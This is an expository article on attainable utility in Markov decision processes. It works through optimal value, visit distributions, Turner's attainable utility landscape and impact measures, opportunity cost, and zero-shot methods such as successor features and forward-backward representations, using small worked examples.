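# Attainable utility: measuring what an environment lets an agent achieve across reward functions

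## Environments, reward functions and optimal value

Attainable utility measures how well an agent can do at a goal from its present position. An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, such as a person, a robot or a program that plays a board game. The term comes from research on the safety of artificial agents, chiefly by Alex Turner, who worked on it as a graduate student at Oregon State University. The underlying mathematics is older and belongs to the theory of Markov decision processes. These are the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward.

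The measure compares how much different situations let an agent do when the agent's goal is unknown. A traveller at an airport with money and a passport can do more than the same traveller in a locked room, and most people would agree without asking where the traveller wants to go. If the destination were known, we could compare the two places by how soon the traveller could arrive from each. Otherwise, we have to decide which destinations count and what to do when the better starting place depends on the destination. For example, the locked room is better for a traveller who wants to spend the evening there.

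The ordinary word for the better position is power. Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes a definition of power, which it credits to Cohen and co-authors, as a position from which arbitrary goals are relatively easier to achieve. Making this definition exact first requires stating what an agent can achieve for a single goal.

### States, actions and goals

The mazes that Foster and Dayan (2002) used for their experiments in *Structure in the Space of Value Functions* illustrate all the parts of a Markov decision process.

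A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, meaning that the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of earlier history. This is called the Markov property. In these mazes, the state is the square the agent occupies, and the smallest maze has 96 squares. If a maze had a locked door and a key, the state would also have to record whether the agent had the key, so the same square with and without the key would count as two states.

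An action is a choice available to the agent. In the maze, the actions are moves north, south, east and west. The transition function, T, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Foster and Dayan let a legal move succeed 80% of the time and replaced it with a random legal move the other 20%, so an agent that tried to move north could end up one square to the east. An environment is deterministic if taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

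A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) covers only policies that involve no randomness and don't depend on the past. For every reward function, at least one such policy is optimal, so this restriction doesn't lower the best achievable value.

The reward function, R, represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which is how much a moment spent in that state counts towards the goal. If the goal is to reach a certain square, R can be 1 on that square and 0 everywhere else. For a more complex goal, R might be 5 on one square, 2 on another and −10 on a third. Any list of real numbers, one for each state, is a reward function.

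The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 1/2, a reward of 8 counts as 8 now, 4 one step from now and 2 a step after that. Discounting keeps the total finite when an agent collects reward forever. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 1/2 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The discount rate also determines how much distant rewards count. A reward ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value at γ = 1/2 and about nine tenths at γ = 0.99.

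A rewardless environment consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount rate, without a reward function. It describes what can happen but not what would be good. Turner and colleagues leave the discount rate out of the environment and treat it as a variable. Here it is fixed, so each value below is a single number.

### Value, optimal value and the Bellman equation

The value of a policy π at state s, for reward function R, is the expected discounted total of reward from s onwards:

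V^π(s, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent passes through, and E is the average over the random transitions. The first term is the reward of the agent's current state, which Turner and colleagues include even though the agent cannot affect it. Other writers assign reward to the transition between states, so their sum starts one step later.

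Suppose that γ is 1/2 and an agent is two steps from a state with reward 8, where it can remain. All other states have reward 0. A policy of going straight there and staying has value 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. Waiting one step first reduces the value to 2.

The optimal value, V∗(s, R), is the greatest value that any policy has at state s under reward function R. In the example it is 4, whether or not the agent ever sets off. It depends on the state and the goal rather than on what the agent actually does, so an agent with a bad policy can be in a state with an optimal value of 4 and collect nothing. Turner and colleagues therefore interpret optimal value as the agent's ability to achieve the goal R. This interpretation is idealised because it considers every policy, including those that no real agent would find, and takes the true transition probabilities for granted.

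Trying the policies one by one is hopeless even in a small maze. With four actions on each of 96 squares there are 4⁹⁶ of them, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids the search by tying the optimal value of each state to the optimal values of the states that can follow it:

V∗(s, R) = R(s) + γ × max over a of [ sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × V∗(s′, R) ]

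In words, the optimal value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the average optimal value of the next state, under the action that makes this average largest. When γ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation at every state. One can find them by starting with any guess, such as 0 for every state, and repeatedly replacing it with the result of putting it through the right-hand side. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

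The total on the right-hand side for each action is called that action's Q-value. In a 2021 interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan explained the Q-value as how well you can achieve your goal if you take that action in that state. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value.

Foster and Dayan wrote the equation in terms of cost, with a minimum in place of the maximum and no discount. Each move has a cost of 1 unless it ends on the goal square, so the optimal value is one less than the expected number of moves to the goal, and lower values are better.

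### The three-state fork

The three-state fork is an environment small enough to solve by hand. From state 1, the agent chooses to move to state 2 or state 3. Both of these states are absorbing, which means that an agent that enters one stays there forever. Transitions are certain, and γ is 1/2.

The calculation starts at the end. From state 2 the only next state is state 2 again, so the Bellman equation reads

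V∗(2, R) = R(2) + ½ V∗(2, R)

and therefore V∗(2, R) = 2R(2). Adding up the rewards directly gives the same answer, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. In the same way V∗(3, R) = 2R(3). At state 1 the agent collects R(1) once and then takes the better branch:

V∗(1, R) = R(1) + ½ max(2R(2), 2R(3)) = R(1) + max(R(2), R(3))

The formula is simple because staying in a valley forever doubles its reward and the one-step delay halves it again. If the path towards state 2 ended in state 3 one time in five, the sum in the Bellman equation would average over the two outcomes, and the optimal value at state 1 would be R(1) + max(0.8R(2) + 0.2R(3), R(3)).

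Here are the optimal values for a few reward functions in the original fork:

| R(1), R(2), R(3) | V∗ at state 1 | V∗ at state 2 | V∗ at state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

An agent whose goal is to be in state 2 does better starting there than on the ridge (state 1), 2 against 1, because it doesn't spend a step getting there. An agent whose goal is state 3 does better starting on the ridge than in state 2, 1 against 0, because it can never reach state 3 from state 2. In the last row, the ridge has the lowest value of the three states, even though it is the only one with a choice, because the step spent there earns nothing. Optimal value for any single goal therefore doesn't establish that the ridge "lets the agent do more". That requires some way of combining many goals, such as POWER, Turner's average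 over reward functions, which leaves out the reward of the present state.

### Where the term comes from

In a Markov decision process, attainable utility is the informal name for optimal value. The attainable utility of a reward function R at state s is V∗(s, R). Turner first used the term in a somewhat different setting. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed a penalty to keep an artificial agent from changing the world more than its task requires. It equated impact with change in the ability to achieve goals, so Turner needed a quantity to measure that ability for each goal.

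The 2018 definition uses the agent's history of actions and observations instead of states, and it has no discount rate. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Attainable utility is the expected utility of the best plan over a set number of further steps, according to the agent's own model of what it will observe. Turner compared utility to the dollars someone has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally. An agent that has shut down has an attainable utility of 0 for every goal, because the definition gives an empty history a utility of 0. Later work on Markov decision processes uses the discounted total of rewards in place of utility.

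The term became more widely used through a sequence of posts that Turner published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019 and 2020 under the screen name TurnTrout. *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) starts with why some things seem like really big deals to people. In *Deducing Impact*, the instalment of 24 September 2019, readers had to find one sentence that would explain impact from the perspective of very different beings, in cases including an asteroid strike, a traffic jam and a supernova. According to the answer in the next post, "Attainable Utility Theory: Why Things Matter", an event matters to an agent through its effect on how well the agent can get what it wants. People do not know their environment's transition probabilities, so for them this has to mean how well they believe they can do, which can differ from the optimal value.

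### One environment, many goals

Researchers in reinforcement learning had noticed well before 2018 that values for many goals carry information about the environment. Foster and Dayan computed the optimal value of every square in a maze for each possible goal square. The values changed a great deal from goal to goal, but the sudden jumps in value stayed at the walls. They then gave the values to a statistical method that sorts squares into regions. In a two-room maze of 98 squares, the values for two goals were enough to yield four regions that followed the layout, although the method was given no coordinates or map. The division was poorer when the two goals were close together. The regions gave a rough outline of the maze but fell well short of its transition probabilities. Foster and Dayan credit the underlying observation about value functions to Drummond (1998).

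Sutton and colleagues went further in 2011 with Horde, a system that keeps a separate value function for each of many goals and can learn them all from one stream of experience. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, call each such function "a chunk of knowledge about the environment". They arranged the optimal values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then used it to train a single approximator that takes both state and goal as input. After training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, the approximator could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth. They wanted faster learning, and the approximator's success depended on structure the goals shared, since the values in every column depend on the same walls and doors.

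All this work varies the goal in a fixed environment, but one can also do the reverse. For example, an agent might have the goal of being in state 2, with reward 1 there and 0 elsewhere. In the original fork, the optimal value at state 1 is 1. It would fall to 2/3 if state 2 led back to state 1 instead of to itself, and to 0 if the path from state 1 to state 2 were missing. Such comparisons rank environments for an agent with a known goal.

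The optimal values for a single goal are a poor way to learn about the environment itself. If the path from state 1 to state 3 closes, the optimal values for this goal remain 1, 2 and 0, because the agent was never going to use that path. If the reward is in state 3 instead, closing the path lowers the optimal value at state 1 from 1 to 0. A change to the environment can leave the optimal values for one goal the same but alter those for another, so Turner's later work takes the attainable utilities of all goals together and calls them the attainable utility landscape.

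## The attainable utility landscape

The attainable utility landscape describes a situation by what agents are able to do in it, and treats the details of the world's state as secondary. Turner proposed this approach in a 2020 post, in the part of his sequence on how agents affect one another. People usually work in the opposite order, picturing the state of the world first and then asking what they could do in it.

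One of his examples is a group of people looking for a place to settle. They ask whether the hills hold goods to trade, whether drinking water is close and whether crops will grow. They don't know everything they will want, so they use these questions as a proxy for future prosperity. Each answer is an attainable utility for one goal, assuming the group settles there. Ore adds no attainable utility until they have tools that can reach it. Once they have settled, working the soil raises the attainable utility of growing food, and polluting the river lowers that of drinking water.

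In another example, the ocean submerges a forest, which makes survival there harder for deer and easier for fish, although the place, the event and the goal are the same for both. According to Turner, how an event affects an agent depends on the agent's capabilities, goals, vantage point and knowledge. A deer on a distant hill loses little, and a deer that never learns of the flood may walk into it.

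A Markov decision process represents three of these. The goal is the reward function, and the vantage point is the current state. Capabilities are part of the actions and transition probabilities, so a deer and a fish at the same spot formally have different environments, and therefore different landscapes. The process leaves out the agent's knowledge, because the optimal value depends on the true transition probabilities, whereas Turner's informal version uses the agent's beliefs.

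### The formal definition

For a rewardless environment with a fixed discount rate, the attainable utility landscape is the set of all pairs

(R, V∗(·, R))

where R is any reward function and V∗(·, R) is its optimal value function, which gives the optimal value at every state. There are infinitely many reward functions, but in the three-state fork one formula for each state covers them all, such as R(1) + max(R(2), R(3)) for state 1.

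The attainable utility landscape at a state is the set of utilities that agents with different reward functions could attain from that state. The futures that an agent can bring about from there determine these values. If we instead fix the reward function and vary the state, we get one agent's prospects from different starting places.

### Visit distributions

A policy and a starting state together determine how often the agent will be in each state. The visit distribution f records this as one number per state, the expected number of visits, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ:

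f(s′) = sum over t of γᵗ × (probability of being in s′ after t steps)

An agent that starts in state 1 of the fork and moves to state 2 spends the first step in state 1 and every later step in state 2. With γ = 1/2, the entries of its visit distribution are 1 for state 1, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 for state 2, and 0 for state 3, which gives (1, 1, 0). An agent that moves to state 3 instead has (1, 0, 1). The only visit distribution from state 2 is (0, 2, 0), and the only one from state 3 is (0, 0, 2).

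The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here, because the agent is in exactly one state at each step, so a policy that visits one state more must visit others less. The same definition covers random transitions. If the path towards state 2 ended in state 3 one time in five, the policy that takes that path would have the visit distribution (1, 0.8, 0.2).

Turner's 2020 post calls a visit distribution a "possibility" and compares it to a film strip of how the future might go. The comparison is loose, since a visit distribution is a discounted total and doesn't always preserve the order of events. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of visit distributions available at state s and use it to formalize the agent's options. They let γ vary, so each policy gives a function of γ instead of a fixed list of numbers. At a terminal state, where every action keeps the agent in place,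 F(s) contains only one such function.

Different policies can have the same visit distribution. For example, two policies might differ only in the actions they specify for states that the agent never enters.

### Optimal value as a maximum

The value of a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards. We can add up this total in order of time, as the definition does, or first collect all the terms that belong to the same state. Each visit to s′ after t steps contributes γᵗR(s′), so all the visits to s′ together contribute f(s′)R(s′). The value of the policy is therefore

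V^π(s, R) = sum over s′ of f(s′) × R(s′)

or f · R for short. The best policy has the largest such sum:

V∗(s, R) = max over f in F(s) of f · R

In the fork, the reward function (0, 3, 2) gives 3 for the visit distribution (1, 1, 0) and 2 for (1, 0, 1), so the optimal value at state 1 is 3. For any reward function R, the two distributions give R(1) + R(2) and R(1) + R(3), so the optimal value is again R(1) + max(R(2), R(3)).

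In this formula, the set F(s) depends only on the environment and γ, while R depends only on the goal. The Bellman equation mixes the environment and the goal, because the best action at each state depends on the reward function. Turner argues that the theory of Markov decision processes should give more prominence to this view, which starts with the structure of the environment and then considers the objective. The view is less useful for computation, because even a small maze can have far too many visit distributions to list.

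### The shape of the landscape at one state

The formula expresses the optimal value at a state as the maximum of finitely many linear functions of R. Four properties follow.

The landscape is piecewise linear. As long as the same visit distribution f is best, the optimal value is f · R, which is linear in R. At state 1 of the fork, the optimal value is R(1) + R(2) when R(2) is larger than R(3), and R(1) + R(3) when R(3) is larger. The two pieces meet in a crease where R(2) = R(3). Away from the crease, the slope with respect to each state's reward equals the number of discounted visits to that state. For the reward function (0, 3, 2), raising R(2) from 3 to 4 raises the optimal value from 3 to 4. Raising R(3) from 2 to 2.5 doesn't change the optimal value, because the best policy never visits state 3.

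The optimal value is monotone in the reward, meaning that if no state's reward falls, the optimal value doesn't either. The entries of a visit distribution f are never negative, so higher rewards can't reduce f · R for any f.

It is sublinear, which combines two conditions. Multiplying every reward by the same number c ≥ 0 multiplies the optimal value by c. And the optimal value of a sum of two reward functions is at most the sum of their optimal values:

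V∗(s, R + R′) ≤ V∗(s, R) + V∗(s, R′)

Turner credits this result to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos. The inequality holds because an agent with the combined goal has to follow one policy, whereas the right-hand side uses the best policy for each goal separately. Suppose R gives a reward of 1 only at state 2, and R′ gives a reward of 1 only at state 3. Both have an optimal value of 1 at state 1. Their sum, (0, 1, 1), also has an optimal value of 1 there, rather than 2, because the agent can go to only one of the two states.

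Finally, the landscape is convex. The optimal value of an average of two reward functions is at most the average of their optimal values. This follows from sublinearity:

V∗(s, ½R + ½R′) ≤ V∗(s, ½R) + V∗(s, ½R′) = ½V∗(s, R) + ½V∗(s, R′)

Turner's statement of the result uses "concave", which would require the opposite inequality. He argues that sublinearity is sufficient, but sublinearity implies convexity. The fork confirms that "concave" is wrong, because the average of the reward functions for states 2 and 3 is (0, ½, ½), which has an optimal value of ½ at state 1, while the average of the two optimal values is 1.

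The inequality means that learning the reward function before acting never lowers the value an agent can expect to achieve. Turner also proves this separately, as convexity requires. Suppose an agent at state 1 knows that it will earn reward either only in state 2 or only in state 3, with equal probability. If it has to move before finding out which, the best it can expect is ½, the optimal value of the averaged reward function. If it finds out first, it can always go to the right state and expects 1.

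### What the landscape fixes about the visit distributions

In convex geometry, the support function of a set takes a direction and returns the largest dot product between that direction and any point in the set, which measures how far the set extends that way. The formula for V∗ has this form, so the landscape at state s is the support function of F(s), with reward functions as the directions.

A support function determines only the convex hull of a set, which consists of the set's points and all their weighted averages. For two points, the convex hull is the line segment between them, and for three points that don't lie on a line, it is a filled triangle.

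We can recover the hull from the landscape because every reward function sets a limit on it. Any point x in the hull must satisfy x · R ≤ V∗(s, R). At state 1 of the fork, a few reward functions are enough:

| Reward function R | V∗(1, R) | What it implies for x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | x₁ is at most 1 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | x₁ is at least 1 |
| (0, −1, 0) | 0 | x₂ is at least 0 |
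| (0, 0, −1) | 0 | x₃ is at least 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | x₂ + x₃ is at most 1 |
| (0, −1, −1) | −1 | x₂ + x₃ is at least 1 |

The only points that satisfy all six conditions have the form (1, p, 1 − p), with p between 0 and 1. They form the segment from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0). An agent that takes the path to state 2 with probability p, and the other path otherwise, has the visit distribution (1, p, 1 − p). Choosing randomly adds only points between the two endpoints, so it can't increase the optimal value for any goal.

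The landscape at a state can't show which points inside the hull the agent could reach with a fixed rule. Suppose that someone adds paths between states 2 and 3 in both directions, so that an agent in either state can stay or cross over. There are now eight policies, and five different visit distributions from state 1:

| Route from state 1 | Visit distribution |
|---|---|
| To 2, then stay | (1, 1, 0) |
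| To 3, then stay | (1, 0, 1) |
| To 2, then to 3 and stay; or to 3, then to 2 and stay | (1, 1/2, 1/2) |
| To 2, then back and forth | (1, 2/3, 1/3) |
| To 3, then back and forth | (1, 1/3, 2/3) |

The third row shows that a visit distribution does not always determine the order of events. One step in state 2 followed by a permanent stay in state 3 gives the same discounted totals as one step in state 3 followed by a permanent stay in state 2, because at γ = 1/2 the first step after the start counts as much as all later steps combined.

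All five points lie on the old segment, so the landscape at state 1 is the same as before. The new paths do change the landscape at state 2, where the optimal value rises from 2R(2) to max(2R(2), R(2) + R(3)) because an agent that was stuck there can now move to state 3. How much of the environment one can recover from the landscapes at all states together is a separate problem.

### Non-dominated visit distributions

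In the fork with the extra paths, only two of the five visit distributions are needed to compute the optimal value at state 1. A visit distribution is non-dominated if it is strictly the best one for at least one reward function. Going to state 2 and staying, (1, 1, 0), is strictly best when only state 2 has a reward, and (1, 0, 1) is strictly best when only state 3 does. The other three are dominated. For instance, alternating between states 2 and 3, starting at state 2, gives R(1) + ⅔R(2) + ⅓R(3), which is less than R(1) plus the larger of R(2) and R(3) unless R(2) and R(3) are equal, in which case all five tie.

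One of Turner and colleagues' example environments has a similar pair of states, and every visit distribution function that alternates between them is dominated.

Turner proves that whenever a dominated visit distribution is optimal for a reward function, at least two non-dominated ones are optimal too. We can therefore delete all the dominated visit distributions from F(s) without changing the optimal value for any reward function. If a reward function gives every state the same reward, for example, all visit distributions tie for optimal. But if we draw the reward function at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of a tie between different optimal visit distributions is zero.

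The non-dominated visit distributions are the corners of the convex hull, meaning the points of the set that aren't weighted averages of the others. Turner shows that a non-dominated point can't be such an average. For a finite set the converse also holds, because every corner is strictly best in some direction. Turner denies the converse, but his counterexample, the point (0.5, 0.5) in a set with (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), fails because that point is one sixth of (1, 0) plus five sixths of (0.4, 0.6).

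If the agent can reach a state with positive probability, at least one non-dominated visit distribution includes visits to it, because some reward function rewards only that state. In a deterministic environment, a state has at least as many non-dominated visit distributions as it has possible next states. This is because, for each next state, some policy achieves more discounted visits to it than any policy that goes elsewhere first.

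Each corner also has a region of reward functions for which it is optimal. If it is optimal for two reward functions, it is optimal for every mixture of them with non-negative weights, so the region is convex. In the fork, the reward functions with R(2) ≥ R(3) form one region and those with R(3) ≥ R(2) form the other, meeting at the crease. Agents with reward functions in the same region can all follow the same optimal policy from state 1, though they may care about their goals to very different degrees.

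### Opportunity cost

An action has an opportunity cost if it makes the agent more able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another. In one of Turner's examples, a hike takes the hiker further from the nearest airport. He proves that opportunity cost exists in an environment exactly when some state has more than one visit distribution.

State 1 of the fork is such a state. Moving to state 2 leads to an optimal value of 2 for an agent that wants to be in state 2 and 0 for an agent that wants to be in state 3. Moving to state 3 reverses these values, so each move leaves one of the agents with a lower optimal value than the other move would.

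The comparison has to be between actions, not between the situations before and after a move. Suppose the path from state 1 to state 3 is missing, so state 1 leads only to state 2. Every state then has only one visit distribution, and by the theorem there is no opportunity cost anywhere. But moving from state 1 to state 2 raises the optimal value for the goal of being in state 2 from 1 to 2, and lowers it for the goal of being in state 1 from 1 to 0. The agent forgoes nothing by making this move, because it had no alternative.

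When stated as a comparison between actions, the theorem has a short proof for deterministic environments. If every state has only one visit distribution, all policies have the same value for every goal, so no action is better than another under any goal. If some state has at least two, then at some state reachable from it the agent can choose between two different next states, x and y. Under the goal that rewards only x, an agent at y needs at least one more step to reach x, so its optimal value at y is at most γ times its optimal value at x. Going to x is therefore strictly better for this goal, and by the same argument going to y is strictly better for the goal that rewards only y.

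A choice can have an opportunity cost even if the agent can reverse it. In an example from Turner, an agent can stay in a green state or a purple state, but has to pass through a black state to get from one to the other. With γ = 1/2, an agent that wants to be in the purple state has an optimal value of 2 there and 1/2 in the green state, because the journey takes two steps. With γ = 0.99, the green state has about 98% of the purple state's value. Turner reports an interpretation by the researcher Rohin Shah that an agent with no discounting could in a sense be in more than one place at once. This interpretation applies only when the cost is purely delay. In the original fork, an agent in state 2 can never reach state 3, so its optimal value for that goal is 0 however patient it is.

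### Objective impact and value impact

Some events matter only to agents with particular goals, while others matter to almost anyone. In *Value Impact*, Turner imagines a planet of robots that value collections of pebbles. If the pebbles turn into worthless blocks of obsidian, it is a disaster for the robots, but a human would hardly notice. An asteroid hitting Earth is bad for humans and for any robots there, because a destroyed robot cannot collect pebbles. Turner calls an effect on agents with goals like one's own a value impact, and an effect on agents in general an objective impact. Many events have both. For example, a promotion brings a position that a particular person wants and money that would help with most goals.

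"Objective" here means general across goals, but an objective impact still depends on the agent. An asteroid strike on Earth has no objective impact on an agent in another galaxy, and finding $100 gives a person more options without changing anything for the rest of the universe.

In the landscape, the distinction concerns how many goals change in optimal value when the environment changes. If the path from state 1 to state 3 closes, the optimal value at state 1 changes from R(1) + max(R(2), R(3)) to R(1) + R(2). Goals with R(3) > R(2) lose R(3) − R(2), and all other goals lose nothing. The goals that lose are those in the region of the visit distribution that has become unavailable. One precise meaning of "goals like one's own" is therefore goals in the same region.

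The fork has too few branches to separate the two kinds of impact clearly. Suppose instead that state 1 led to 100 absorbing states, and that we drew each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Closing one path would then lower the optimal value for 1% of goals, those that rank its destination highest. Closing 99 paths would lower it for 99% of goals, and closing 50 would lower it for half, which is hard to classify as either kind of impact. Turner told a reader that he wouldn't draw an exact line, since any natural impact seems to affect either a very low or a very high percentage of agents. Intermediate cases are easy to construct, so his claim is about which environments and events are typical. The percentages also depend on how we weight the reward functions.

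High percentages are common, Turner argues, because the best plans for many goals share part of their route. For example, people in the same city who fly to random places on Earth mostly leave from the same airport. Closing that airport worsens the best plan for almost everyone there who wants to travel far, while closing one hotel at a destination affects few of them.

Counting the goals whose optimal value changes isn't enough to identify objective impact, because every step the agent takes would qualify. A single step from state 1 to state 2 changes the optimal value from R(1) + max(R(2), R(3)) to 2R(2), and these differ for almost every reward function. The same is true of any move between two states, in any environment with γ below 1. The size and direction of the changes must therefore count too. A step down one branch raises the optimal value for some goals and lowers it for others,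 whereas the asteroid lowers it a great deal for nearly all of them. Turner's informal account reflects this by describing other people as affecting someone objectively when they increase or decrease many of that person's attainable utilities together.

No event affects every goal. An agent that gives every state the same reward c has an optimal value of c/(1 − γ) at every state of every environment with discount rate γ. Turner accepts that an agent that finds all outcomes equally good would be indifferent to the asteroid, but he sets such agents aside as contrived because they would make up a tiny share of any reasonable distribution over goals and wouldn't do much anyway.

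One of his exercises follows a lottery winner who spends most of the prize on a majority stake in a large logging company, which fails two months later. The prize raises the attainable utility of nearly every goal, since money is useful for most of them. Buying the stake makes the winner better able to decide which forests the company cuts, but less able to do things that require ready cash. The failure ends the winner's control over logging. It also lowers the attainable utility of nearly every goal that money would have served, because the winner can no longer sell the shares and use the proceeds for something else.

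The size of an impact also depends on what the agent expected. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner imagines people who have grown up expecting the sun to explode. Learning that it won't is a big deal for them, while the expected explosion would have no impact. The relevant comparison is therefore between the landscape after the event and the one the agent expected, which may differ from the landscape just before the event.

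A reader of *Value Impact* objected that its examples of objective impact were of two kinds. Staying alive matters to agents in general, but cash matters only where others accept it, and it would be useless on the robots' planet if they traded in pebbles. In a Markov decision process, whether others accept cash is part of the transition probabilities. The effect of finding $100 therefore depends on the environment, and it can raise the optimal value for nearly all goals on Earth but not on the planet that trades in pebbles.

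## Computing the landscape and recovering the environment from it

An environment and its discount rate determine the attainable utility landscape, but larger environments rarely have formulas as simple as those of the three-state fork. Foster and Dayan's smallest maze has 96 squares, so about 8 × 10²⁸ reward functions give each square a reward of 0 or 1, which is too many to solve the Bellman equation for each one.

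Solving a few reward functions and adding up the answers doesn't work either, because optimal value is only sublinear in the reward. Successor features instead use the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the part of a policy's value that depends on the environment from the part that depends on the reward function. The method describes each state s by a list of d numbers, its features φ(s), and covers reward functions that are weighted sums of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For each stored policy π, the agent learns the expected discounted totals of the features after taking action a in state s and then following π:

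ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

These totals are the successor features. The Q-value of π for the new reward function is ψ^π(s, a) · w, so a new goal requires only new weights. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is a visit distribution and w is the reward function.

The agent then chooses its actions by generalised policy improvement. In each state, it computes ψ · w for every stored policy and every action, and takes the action with the highest result. If the successor features are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well from every state as the best stored policy.

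In the fork, one stored policy is enough. Even if that policy always moves from state 1 to state 2, its successor features also cover the other action, whose visit distribution is (1, 0, 1). For the reward function (0, 2, 3), the two actions have Q-values of 2 and 3, so the agent correctly goes to state 3.

One policy may not be enough when the agent has to make two decisions in a row. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 or state 3, and state 2 leads to state 4 or state 5. States 3, 4 and 5 are absorbing, and γ is 1/2. The only stored policy moves from state 2 to state 5. A new reward function gives 1 in state 3, 10 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere. From state 1, going to state 4 is worth 5 and going to state 3 is worth 1. But the stored policy never reaches state 4, so moving to state 2 and then following that policy is worth 0, and the agent goes to state 3. Storing another policy that moves from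 state 2 to state 4 would fix this.

The features are another source of error. One feature per state can express any reward function but is impractical in a large environment. With fewer features, a common approach is to choose the weights that minimise the squared error over a sample of states with known rewards.

Suppose state 1 has reward 0 and leads to three absorbing states, 2, 3 and 4, with rewards 3, 5 and 0. The features distinguish every state except 3 and 4, which look the same. If the sample contains each state equally often, the fit gives state 2 a reward of 3 and states 3 and 4 a reward of 2.5 each. The agent therefore goes to state 2 and gets a value of 3 instead of 5. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) raises the same problem, that a fit that reduces the error over all states can get the highest rewards wrong and so select a worse policy.

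### Universal value function approximators

Schaul and colleagues' universal value function approximators estimate optimal values directly, using one learned function that takes a state and a goal as input. This function can estimate values for a new goal without further training, but the estimate may be wrong if the goal differs too much from those used in training.

The method also can't handle a goal that its input can't express. If the training goals are single squares to reach, there is no input for reaching the nearer of two squares, or for reaching one square while avoiding another. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) use these examples to argue for a method that accepts any reward function after training.

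### Forward-backward representations

Their method, the forward-backward representation, starts from the discounted number of times a policy visits each state-action pair. M^π(s, a, s′, a′) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a′ in state s′ if it starts with action a in state s and then follows π. Multiplying these counts by the rewards and adding them up gives the Q-values of π for any reward function r.

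A table of these counts for every policy would be far too large. Touati and Ollivier replace it with two learned functions, F and B. B gives each state–action pair d numbers. F also returns d numbers, but it takes a state, an action and a list z of d numbers that represents the goal. Each z has its own policy π_z, and an exact representation satisfies two conditions:

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)

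π_z(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z) · z

These are the conditions for a finite environment. The practical version also weights each pair by how often it occurs in the training data.

For a new reward function r, the agent computes z as the sum of r(s′, a′)B(s′, a′) over all pairs and follows π_z. Multiplying both sides of the first condition by r(s′, a′) and summing over all pairs shows that the Q-value of π_z for r is F(s, a, z) · z. By the second condition, π_z always takes an action that maximizes this Q-value, so its Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and π_z is optimal for r. The attainable utility of r at s is therefore the largest F(s, a, z) · z over all actions, which means that an exact F and B determine the whole landscape.

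An exact solution exists if d is at least the number of state–action pairs. B can then copy the reward function, so that z = r, and F can list the discounted visits of an optimal policy for r. In the fork, rewards depend only on the state, so d = 3 is enough. For z = (0, 3, 2) and the move to state 2, F is the visit distribution (1, 1, 0), and F · z is 3.

Training uses recorded transitions without rewards. It repeatedly picks a random z and adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits from one state–action pair equal the present visit plus γ times the predicted visits from the next pair. After training, the user can specify a target pair directly by setting z to the value of B there. Subtracting a multiple of B at other pairs from z makes the agent avoid them. If the reward function is unknown, the agent has to collect a sample of rewards and average r × B over it to get z.

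Touati and Ollivier also bound how much value the policy loses when training is imperfect. If the error in the predicted visits, relative to the training data, averages at most ε from every starting pair, the policy's value is within 3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99 this is 300ε‖r‖, so the guarantee becomes weak when distant rewards carry a lot of weight.

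With a small d, the representation loses some of the reward function. In a maze with four rooms, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, because the representation blurred the reward over nearby squares. In Ms. Pacman, with 148 screen positions as goals, about 100 dimensions were enough to navigate. With the best d, the method matched approaches trained specifically to reach goals. For more complex goals, such as reaching the nearer of two targets, Touati and Ollivier showed successful example paths but no success rates. The method also depends on good exploration, since F and B can't reliably describe parts of the environment that are missing from the data.

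### Zero-shot reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this line of work zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the agent gets a policy for a new reward function without further training. They often call the trained systems behavioural foundation models. By late 2025 there were enough methods for *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) to propose a taxonomy of them.

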